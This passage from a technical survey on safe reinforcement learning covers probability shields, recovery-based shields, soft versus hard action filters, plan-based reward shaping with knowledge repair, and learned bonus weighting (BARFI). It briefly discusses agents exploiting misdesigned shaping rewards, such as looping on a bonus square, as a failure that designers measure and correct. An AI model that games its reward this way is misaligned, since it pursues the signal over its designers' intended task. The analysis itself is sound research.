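|---|---|---|---|
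| 5 in 100 | 1 | 18.6% | Block |
| 50 in 1,000 | 1 | 9.3% | Allow |
| 50 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 12.3% | Block |
| 110 in 2,200 | 1,000 | 9.9% | Allow |

Hoeffding's bound is wider than necessary for rare events. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, gives upper bounds of about 11.3 percent for 5 slips in 100 trials and 6.5 percent for 50 in 1,000. Neither method makes the trials safe. Collecting 1,000 trials of an action with a 5 percent risk causes about 50 slips, unless the designer has a simulator that reproduces the risk correctly.

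### Shielding against a whole set of models

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from such ranges. They use Clopper–Pearson intervals for the transition probabilities and calculate the risk from the most harmful values within them. If the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, the real risk can't be higher than the calculated one.

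Their shield also limits total risk by giving the agent a budget. Suppose an agent with a budget of 10 percent takes an action that leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the safest policy carries a risk of 0 percent from the first state and 4 percent from the second. The agent can reserve 2 percent for the first state and 18 percent for the second, because the average is 10 percent. In the four-step task, using the action with a 10 percent risk once exhausts the budget, so the shield forbids a second use even if the first went well.

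They prove that every policy their shield admits meets the requirement under every model in the set. Under further conditions, the designer can also bring the best reward available under the shield arbitrarily close to that of the best policy that is safe under all these models. Any remaining false prohibitions then come mainly from the width of the intervals, which shrinks as data accumulate.

The designer still has to know which states matter for safety and be able to sample every action in each of them. They also need either a list of the possible outcomes or a minimum probability for any possible outcome, because no number of trials can prove that an unseen outcome is impossible. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 2 percent, 200 trials will miss a particular one less than 2 percent of the time, but the same number of trials would almost certainly miss an outcome with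 a probability of one in a million.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, including a version of Pacman in which the agent collects coins and avoids a ghost. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action and set the overall confidence at 95 percent. With small and moderate samples, shields built from observed frequencies alone often missed the required level of safety, though their agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met that level wherever the program could build one. In a version of Pacman with slippery floors, small samples left the intervals so wide that the program could not build a shield. With larger samples, rewards approached those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

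In four of the six tasks, the requirement allowed a violation in up to half of all episodes, so meeting it did not mean accidents were rare. The tests also used only 15 episodes in each of three runs, too few to distinguish a 5 percent violation rate from an 8 percent one. The main support for the method is therefore the proof.

The method's safety record excludes the sampling, which took place in a simulator and was not counted as harm. One of the tasks has 225 grid squares and five actions, so taking 20,000 samples of each combination would require 22.5 million moves. The designer could not safely make that many unshielded moves on a real machine.

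### Learning the probabilities while the shield is running

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) let the agent collect the data during its normal training. The designer lists the possible transitions but not their probabilities. The program counts the transitions that occur, recalculates the probability intervals every 1,000 episodes and builds a new shield from them. In the main experiments, the shield allowed actions with a risk of up to 5 percent over the next 100 steps. If no action met that limit, it allowed those within one percentage point of the safest.

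At first the intervals are so wide that almost every action looks unsafe. A robust shield treats a rarely tried action like one known to be dangerous, and if it blocks both, the agent never gathers the data needed to tell them apart. An optimistic shield uses the lower end of each interval instead of the upper end. After 5 slips in 100 trials, a robust shield with a 10 percent limit blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

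Brorholt and colleagues mostly used robust shields but let the agent ignore them when exploring. At each step, the agent had a 5 percent chance of taking a random action from the full set, including forbidden ones. This exception removes the guarantee during training, because the agent makes about five unshielded choices on average in a 100-step episode. When the researchers restricted exploration to allowed actions, the agent tended to stop exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five tasks it missed better ones.

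They compared the method with a penalty for accidents but no shield, and with a shield computed from the true probabilities. One task, "gravity", rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. With the penalty alone, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2 percent of episodes, because the checkpoint rewards outweighed the penalty. With the penalty and the adaptive shield, it was unsafe in about 4 percent. The shield with the true probabilities was about as safe (4.5 percent), but its agent earned an average reward of 19.86, compared with 8.27 for the agent with the adaptive shield. Not knowing the probabilities thus more than halved the reward at a similar level of safety.

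During training, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations as the shield with the true probabilities in most tasks, and generally fewer than the penalty alone. But it did not prevent all of them. In a task where an aircraft has to avoid another that changes altitude at random, 8.3 percent of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. The shield rarely found an action within the limit there, so it mostly relied on its fallback. A robust shield was also not always safer in this task. The agent had visited one imperfect route so often that the route's interval was narrow, and the shield kept the agent on it instead of allowing less familiar routes that might have been safer.

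The number of steps the shield looks ahead mattered as much as the quality of the estimates. In the "crossroads" task, the agent starts by choosing between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it might slip, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps.

| Steps of lookahead | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
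| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 100 | 0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At the crossroads, a shield with a shorter lookahead let the agent take the dangerous road. In the gravity task, a longer lookahead made the agent safer but left it with almost no reward.

### Keeping a way back to safety

A robot arm or a moving cart has infinitely many states, so a program can't list them all. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead checks whether the system could still recover after the agent's next action. It relies on a backup controller, usually a simple one designed to stabilize the system, and on a region around the system's resting point that the system provably never leaves while that controller is running.

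Before each action, the program predicts what would happen if the system took that action and then handed control to the backup for a fixed number of steps. The predictions come from Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a range of likely outcomes and widen it where there are few data. If the whole range stays within the safety limits and ends inside the backup's region, the agent may take the action. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately. A wrong model can make the program miss a hazard if its ranges are too narrow, or hand control to the backup unnecessarily if they are too wide.

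The designer must supply the backup controller and a region that is valid for the real system, and the system must start inside that region. The proof also assumes smooth dynamics, disturbances within known bounds, roughly bell-shaped prediction errors and a well-calibrated model, meaning one whose predicted ranges contain the true outcome as often as stated. Even then, the small risks allowed at each step add up. In a hopping-robot task, Goodall and Belardinelli allowed a risk of 0.01 percent per step over 1,000 steps, so the guaranteed probability of a safe run was only 90 percent.

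By the end of training, the shielded agents were safe in every test on all ten tasks, averaged over five runs. Early in training, they violated the safety limits because the model was not yet well calibrated. The proof does not cover that period, when an agent most needs protection.

Staying safe sometimes meant giving up much of the reward. In a task where the agent had to move a cart at a set speed while balancing a pole, the shielded agent's average return was 30.7. An agent trained with PPO and an adjustable penalty for violations earned 171 but was safe only 81 percent of the time. On the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The backup kept the robot upright and collected the full 1,000 points for doing so, whether or not the agent could hop forward. A designer could easily miss this by looking only at the safety rate and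 the return, so the share of steps on which the shield intervenes is also worth reporting.

### Soft and hard versions of one filter

If the risk estimate may be wrong, a designer can make risky actions less likely instead of forbidding them. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches using the same learned estimates. Their agents adapt to new tasks by taking a record of earlier episodes as input, without updating their weights. Each agent has a limit on the costs it may incur in an episode, for example by touching obstacles. Four networks predict the future cost of each candidate action, and the filter uses the highest prediction.

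The hard filter removes every candidate action whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget. If none remains, it picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. If an action would overspend by x, the soft filter multiplies its weight by e⁻ˣ. When two actions are otherwise equally likely and only one would overspend, by 1, the agent chooses the overspending action 27 percent of the time under the soft filter and never under the hard one.

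The hard filter is safer than the soft filter when the predictions are correct, but it can be less safe when they are wrong. Suppose the remaining budget is 2, and the true costs are 1.8 for action A and 2.6 for action B. With correct predictions, the hard filter always selects A, while the soft filter selects B about 35 percent of the time, for an average cost of 2.08. Now suppose the networks wrongly predict 2.2 for A and 1.9 for B. The hard filter then always selects B, at a cost of 2.6, while the soft filter selects B only 55 percent of the time, for an average cost of 2.24.

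In most of the five test environments, the two filters led to similar rewards and costs. On a grid with hidden obstacles, the hard filter slightly lowered both. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, however, the hard filter raised the reward but also the cost. HalfCheetah also had the largest error in predicting the agent's next internal state, 0.046 compared with less than 0.01 in the other four environments. Kwon and colleagues suggest that small errors there moved actions across the hard threshold. That fits the calculation above, but one environment is weak evidence. A higher average cost also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent exceeded its budget.

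The experiment shows that hard blocking is not necessarily safer when the filter relies on learned predictions. This is not a reason to soften a shield whose model is reliable. The soft filter never rules out an action, so it would be a poor choice where a single accident is unacceptable.

### Soft guidance in training and a hard filter afterwards

Designers could combine the two kinds of guidance by using penalties or shaping rewards during training and a hard filter after deployment. The agent could then discover during training that some of the designers' beliefs are wrong, and the filter would block the dangerous actions that remain. This only makes sense if accidents during training do little harm, as in a simulator.

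Kwon and colleagues come closest to testing this combination. They trained agents with a penalty for costs, then tested them on new tasks with and without a filter. They used the soft filter for the main comparison, but the hard one performed similarly in most environments. After the first few episodes, the filtered agents earned more reward in four of the five environments and had equal or lower costs in all five. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the filter raised the average return from 248 to 324 and cut the average cost from 1.34 to 0.34. In HalfCheetah, it reduced the cost from 1.84 to 0.35 but also cut the return from 253 to 154.

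The filter may not be the only cause of these gains. The filtered agents were also trained to predict their next internal state, rewards and costs, which changed the part of the network that the policy uses. A cleaner test would give both agents the same training and switch the filter on for only one.

Goodall and Belardinelli use a related combination. Their agent practises inside the learned model without a shield, since accidents there are harmless, and receives no further reward in a practice run after its first violation. The shield controls its actions in the real environment. The trained policy was still unsafe when they ran it without the shield, so the agent needed the hard filter despite the soft guidance.

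A filter added only after training can also leave the agent stuck, as a late mask can on the robot's short route. Training with the filter, at least towards the end, lets the agent learn a route it can finish. The gravity results support using both the penalty and the shield during training, since the penalty failed without the shield. However, Brorholt and colleagues did not test adding the shield after training with the penalty alone, so their results don't show how much the timing mattered.

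If the shield stays fixed, the learner can treat the shield and the environment as one environment. Potential-based shaping then leaves the best policy under the shield unchanged, and a potential that points toward a forbidden route only slows learning. Penalizing the agent each time the shield intervenes is riskier, because if the shield wrongly forbids a safe action, the agent also learns to avoid that action and may keep avoiding it after someone corrects the shield.

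## Testing for sensitivity and repairing the knowledge

A good training result doesn't prove that the knowledge behind a shield or a potential was right. A designer can learn more by adding errors to that knowledge on purpose and measuring the damage. If an added error ruins training, a real error of the same kind could too, so the facts it changed are the ones to check most carefully.

### Adding errors on purpose

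The test needs at least three groups of agents: one trained without the knowledge, one with the knowledge as written, and one with a corrupted version. Every group should get the same training budget and equally careful tuning. In *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023) returned to a small platform game in which plain Q-learning had failed in an earlier study. When they reduced its exploration and learning rate after each success instead of after each episode, it reliably found the goal within 250,000 steps. The guided agents were usually only slightly better.

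Each corrupted version should contain one kind of error. For the household robot, one version might omit the sliding door, another might claim that the brass key opens the kitchen, and another might multiply every potential by ten. If a version combines errors, one can hide the effect of another. For example, a mask that wrongly forbids the study would hide the harm done by a potential that rates the study too highly. The designer can then vary the amount of each error, such as by adding one, two or three false facts.

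*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) separates errors in this way. Its method estimates a reward function as a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. One test left out features that the true reward depended on. Another fixed the three largest weights at their correct values, which gave the learner no false information but left it fewer weights to adjust. In that second test, the method still scored −141.4, above the baseline's −153.2, so this restriction alone did not remove its advantage.

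That test used only three runs per corrupted version, and so few runs can mislead. If two versions both succeed 70 percent of the time, even ten runs of each will differ by three or more successes about 22 percent of the time by chance.

### What to measure and how to read it

The designer should record early performance, final performance and harm during training. Early performance could be measured as the task reward collected in the first tenth of training. To measure final performance, the designer should remove the guidance and score the agent on the original reward. If the guidance is a mask or shield, they should also score the agent with it in place, and remove it only in a simulator. They should count harm separately, because the task reward may not penalize damage such as scratched furniture.

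Bahrpeyma also recommends comparing the training reward with the original reward throughout training, because a growing gap can be a sign that the agent is exploiting the guidance. If the guidance changes during training, another group of agents should train with the guidance frozen.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The corrupted version learns more slowly but ends with the same score | The error costs only time |
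| It ends with a lower score, but longer training closes the gap | The error costs time, and the budget was too short |
| It ends with a lower task score, but its training reward is higher than that of a policy known to work | The guidance changed the optimum |
| It ends with a lower score, and the rule blocks every policy known to work well | The optimum may be out of reach |
| It scores well with the mask or shield but badly without it | The agent depends on the constraint |
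| It helps as much as the original knowledge | The benefit may not come from what the knowledge says |
| It ends with the same score but causes more accidents on the way | The error matters if training takes place on a real machine |
| Deleting a fact improves the results | The fact may be false, or the learner may be using it badly |

The result in the last row suggests that deleting each fact in turn and retraining could find real errors, but with 20 facts and ten runs each, this takes 200 training runs. Letting the agent check suspicious facts while it learns often takes less compute.

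### How a plan becomes a potential

In *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) corrupted an agent's knowledge of a maze and had the agent repair it. They wrote the knowledge, such as which rooms connect and which room contains which flag, in STRIPS, a language that describes each action by its preconditions and effects. For example, taking flag D requires being in room D and results in holding flag D. A program called a planner then searches for a plan, which is a sequence of actions leading to a goal.

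Another program turns the plan into a list of situations, numbered from 0. The potential of a state is

Φ(s) = ω × (number of the matching situation)

where ω is the maximum reward divided by the number of steps in the plan. Many squares of the maze match the same situation, so the agent still has to learn the individual moves. A state that matches nothing in the plan keeps the potential of the last state that did, so that the agent can explore without an immediate penalty for leaving the plan. Terminal states have zero potential.

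The maze had five rooms, two halls and six flags. Each agent observed its position and which flags it held. Reaching the exit ended the episode and gave a reward of 100 for each flag collected. The agents learned with Sarsa, using a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.1.

### Flags that do not exist

The corrupted plans included one, two or three flags that weren't in the maze. Efthymiadis and colleagues illustrate the problem with a smaller maze whose only flag is in room A. The faulty plan adds a flag C in room C and contains these situations:

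| Number | Location | Flags held |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hall A | None |
| 1 | Hall B | None |
| 2 | Room C | None |
| 3 | Room C | C |
| 4 | Hall B | C |
| 5 | Hall A | C |
| 6 | Room A | C |
| 7 | Room A | C and A |
| 8 | Hall A | C and A |
| 9 | Room D, with the exit | C and A |

One false fact makes most of the plan useless, even though the other facts are correct. Every situation from number 3 onward requires flag C, so the agent can never reach any of them. With a maximum reward of 100 and nine steps, the potential rises only to about 22, in room C. If the program requires an exact match, the agent gets no shaping reward for picking up the real flag or carrying it to the exit.

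In the full maze, Efthymiadis and colleagues trained each agent for 50,000 episodes and repeated every experiment ten times. The agent that kept the faulty plan performed worse than the agent with the correct plan throughout training. The results changed little after the first 5,000 episodes.

The 2016 experiments did not include an agent without a plan. Efthymiadis (2014), in *Knowledge-Based Reward Shaping with Knowledge Revision in Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same kind of test with such an agent and 30 repetitions. The agent without a plan did worst, so even a plan with two or three false flags was better than none. However, Grześ and Kudenko had earlier found cases where a flawed plan was worse than no plan.

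Episode length is a poor measure of success in this maze. In the tests with missing facts, the baseline agent, which had no plan, finished quickly because it went to the exit without collecting all the flags.

### Why policy invariance did not rescue the agent

A score that stays low for 45,000 episodes looks like a changed optimum, but potential-based shaping can't cause one. Efthymiadis notes that the agents would converge to the same optimal policy if they could train forever. (Strictly, an agent that never stops exploring also has to reduce ε over time.)

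The time needed can far exceed the budget. If an uncollected flag lies five unattractive moves away, an agent with four possible moves and ε = 0.1 makes all five in a row only about once in 100 million attempts. With 200 attempts per episode, 50,000 episodes provide only ten million. The potential also acts as a set of wrong initial values, and correcting them is slow in itself.

The way the agent represents the maze probably made this worse. Its Q-values depend on which flags it holds, and six flags allow 64 combinations. When it picks up a new flag by luck, it may have a combination for which it hasn't yet learned the way to the exit. A correct plan would guide it from there, but the faulty plan doesn't cover this situation. The flag brings no reward until the agent reaches the exit, so the agent may need to find the flag by luck several times before it learns to collect it.

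### Checking a fact before deleting it

The repair method from the 2016 paper gives each flag in the plan a confidence based on how often the agent has found it so far. After every episode, the program marks any flag with a confidence below 0.3 for checking. The formula divides successes by failures, so 0.3 means finding the flag in about 23 percent of episodes. In the worked example, however, a flag found in the only episode so far has a confidence of 1, which suggests the program uses the share of successful episodes instead.

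A low confidence value doesn't prove that the flag is missing, because the agent may not have explored the right corner. The next time it enters the room, it therefore stops following its policy and tries every move once from every square it can reach in the room. When a square has no untried moves left, or a move takes the agent out of the room, the program jumps the agent back to a square with untried moves. A six-by-six room requires up to 144 moves, plus the jumps. Each move or jump counts as a time step, but the agent doesn't update its Q-values during this search.

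If the agent finds the flag, the program resets its confidence value. Otherwise, the program deletes the flag from the knowledge base and computes a new plan. In the small maze, this reduces the ten situations to five, all of which the agent can reach.

After a few hundred episodes, the agent using this method performed as well as the agent given the correct plan. Tests with up to eight false flags gave similar results. In the thesis experiments, the agent began revising its plan around episode 50 and had corrected it by about episode 400.

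The jumps require a simulator that can return to an earlier state, which a real robot can't do. Searching each square once also works only if actions always have the same result. If a gripper picks up an object on half its attempts, a program that tries once would delete a true fact half the time. Five attempts would reduce this risk to about 3 percent. For environments with chance events, Efthymiadis instead built the potential from a small model of the rooms and updated the model's probabilities from experience. Adaptive shields also update a model from experience, but use it for safety.

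The 2016 method also can't add facts that the designer left out. Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2013) had already tested a simple remedy in *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping*. If the agent picks up a flag that isn't in the plan, the program adds the flag to the knowledge base and replans. No search is necessary because picking up the flag proves that it exists. In the thesis experiments, these additions began around episode 100 and were usually complete by episode 600. But the agent had to find the missing flag by chance, and sometimes it never did. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (2025) addresses this weakness by rewarding the agent for visiting unfamiliar states as well as for following a plan, and by learning new plan actions from experience.

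### What happens when the potential changes

Correcting a potential during training can temporarily make the agent's estimates worse. A tabular learner's estimate of an action's value is the shaped Q-value plus the state's potential. Suppose the designer gave a state a potential of 1, and its best action is worth 0.81. After long training, the shaped Q-value is −0.19, so the sum is correct. If the designer now lowers the potential to 0.8, a much better guess, the sum falls to 0.61 and the agent has to relearn the value. A repair therefore helps most in states where the agent has little experience. Where its estimates are already accurate, the designer can cancel the change by adding the old potential minus the new one to the Q-values.

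Many learners also store past steps with their rewards and reuse them for later updates. Bahrpeyma warns against replacing only one of the two potentials in a stored shaping reward, because old and new potentials don't cancel. The program can recompute both from the corrected potential, but the learner still has to adapt to the new rewards.

### Automatic repair of planning models

Designers can now ask language models to repair the facts and action descriptions that a planner uses. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) tested this on faulty planning models written in PDDL, a widely used planning language, using plans that should work and plans that should fail. The best language model reached an F₁ score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.87, compared with 0.49 for a conventional repair program. But its repaired planning models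 passed only 82 percent of the tests on average, and only 6 percent in one domain, so a designer should rerun every test plan after a repair.

*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) has a language model repeatedly revise a planning specification using error messages from a solver. The first version solved 46.2 percent of the tasks, and five rounds of repair raised this to 70.8 percent. The first round added 10.3 percentage points and the fifth only 1.5. A solver can detect a missing precondition or an unreachable goal, but it checks only the specification, so someone still has to compare the specification with the environment to find that room C has no flag.

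### Working around an imperfect model

The agent can also learn to complete the task without anyone correcting the model. *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity* (Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up the right key, recharge and go through a locked door. The human wrongly models any key as working and the door as staying open, and leaves out the battery. An agent that picks up the nearest key and goes straight to the door will fail.

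Their program ignores the planned actions and extracts only landmarks, facts that must become true in every plan the model allows, such as holding a key and then opening the door. For each landmark, the agent learns several skills, which are policies that reach the landmark in different ways. A skill's reward at a landmark is

1 + α log p(z | s)

where p(z | s) is the probability that skill z was the one in use, given that the agent ended in state s. If no other skill ends there, p is 1 and the reward is 1. If two skills end there equally often, p is 0.5, and with α = 1 the reward drops to 0.31. One skill may therefore learn to open the door with an empty battery and another with a full one. A separate learner uses the task reward to find out which combination of skills reaches the goal.

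Guan and colleagues require that at least one successful run reaches the facts in an order that some plan in the model allows. The planned actions don't have to be possible. Over ten runs per task, their agents learned a household, a crafting and a platform-game task with high success rates, while plain Q-learning and landmark-based shaping failed.

Müller and colleagues found that plan-based shaping could do as well or better with a suitable potential. They compared an ordinary potential, which rises by the same amount at each step of the plan, with an exponential one, which grows 32-fold at each step. They trained each agent for 500,000 steps.

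| Task and error in the plan | Plain Q-learning | Diverse skills | Ordinary potential | Exponential potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, plan allows the wrong keys | Reliable in 40% of runs | More reliable than Q-learning | Reliable by the end | Reliable, and faster |
| Household, with ten useless steps added | Same task, no plan | Slightly slower than before | Never succeeded | Best success rate |
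| Crafting, steps in an impossible order | Never succeeded | Never succeeded | One run succeeded, unreliably | All ten runs succeeded |

The diverse skills failed at crafting because the plan broke their ordering condition. The agent could carry only one piece of wood, but the plan required it to collect four before making anything. The shaped agents could skip impossible steps and return to them later.

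The ordinary potential failed on the longer household plan because of how shaping treats waiting. Reaching a new step earns a bonus, but every move without further progress costs (1 − γ)Φ. Müller and colleagues calculate how many such moves the agent can make before these costs exceed the bonus:

n = log(Φ_old/Φ_new) / log γ − 1

With γ = 0.99, the agent can make about 68 moves after going from step 1 to step 2, but only 5 after going from step 15 to step 16. If reaching the next subgoal takes more moves than that, the agent's early experience teaches it to avoid the later steps. With the exponential potential, the agent can make about 344 moves after every step.

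This solution has a drawback that the experiments could not reveal. The potential ten steps before the end of a plan is the goal reward divided by 32¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵ for a reward of 1. A tabular learner can still rank such small values, but a neural network is unlikely to learn from them. A base smaller than 32 would make the early rewards larger.

In *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance* (Brugnara, Valentini and Micheli, 2025), the learner corrects an existing heuristic instead of learning one from scratch. The planner then searches with both the learned heuristic and a symbolic one, so it doesn't depend entirely on either.

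### Learning how much weight a bonus deserves

If the knowledge is an extra reward instead of a plan, the program can learn how strongly to apply it. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, call their method BARFI. It trains the agent on

φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) × task reward + φ₃(s) × designer's bonus

where φ₁ is a learned extra reward and φ₂ and φ₃ are learned weights. The method works on two levels. The inner level trains a policy on the combined reward, and the outer level adjusts φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ to improve that policy's score on the task reward alone. If the bonus misleads the agent, the outer level can reduce its weight to zero or make it negative.

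In a grid test, the agent received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and, through the designer's mistake, 50 each time it entered the central square. With a discount factor of 0.99, stepping in and out of that square forever would yield a total discounted reward of about 2,500. BARFI learned to penalize the agent for entering the square.

They then compared the method with simply adding the bonus and with a form of potential-based shaping. In Cart Pole, the bonus rewarded actions recommended by either a good or a bad policy. In Mountain Car, it rewarded either a good policy's actions or high speed, which is only partly useful. The maximum scores are 500 for Cart Pole and about 1 for Mountain Car.

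| Method | Cart Pole, good bonus | Cart Pole, bad bonus | Mountain Car, good bonus | Mountain Car, speed bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights (BARFI) | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Bonus added directly | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based version | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The learned weights lowered performance slightly when the bonus was good but prevented a collapse when it was bad, a worthwhile trade-off for a designer who doubts the bonus.

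The last row is weak evidence against potential-based shaping. In Cart Pole, Gupta and colleagues used the bonus as a potential for actions but did not add the potential back when the agent chose an action. This lowers the value of whatever the adviser recommends, as uncorrected advice does. It explains why the agent failed with the good adviser and got a perfect score with the bad one.

The speed bonus depends only on the state, so its failure has another cause. Gupta and colleagues prove that, for a basic policy-gradient learner, a state potential leaves the average update unchanged and may make the updates noisier. The potential therefore doesn't directly help such a learner find a rare reward.

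BARFI first trains on the plain sum of the two rewards for a fixed number of episodes, so a bad bonus can still cause accidents early on. The outer level learns from differences in task reward, so it can't learn if the agent never reaches the goal and every weighting scores zero. If the designer's bonus protects something the task reward omits, such as the furniture, BARFI will learn to ignore the bonus whenever it slows deliveries.

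Recent work has reduced the computation needed for two-level learning and tested the weights on new tasks. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the second derivatives that BARFI has to approximate. It also states a condition for the problem to be well defined: for each weighting, the best policy must be unique, or all the best policies must have the same task score. If a bonus makes delivering the cup and waiting in the kitchen equally good for the inner learner, the task score for that weighting depends on which policy the learner finds.

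*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a validation score to choose the shaping reward, aiming to find policies that work beyond the training environments. For example, a robot given a bonus for turning left might reach the kitchen in the house where it trained but the stairs in another house. Validation in other houses can reveal this problem, while a score from the training house alone would not.
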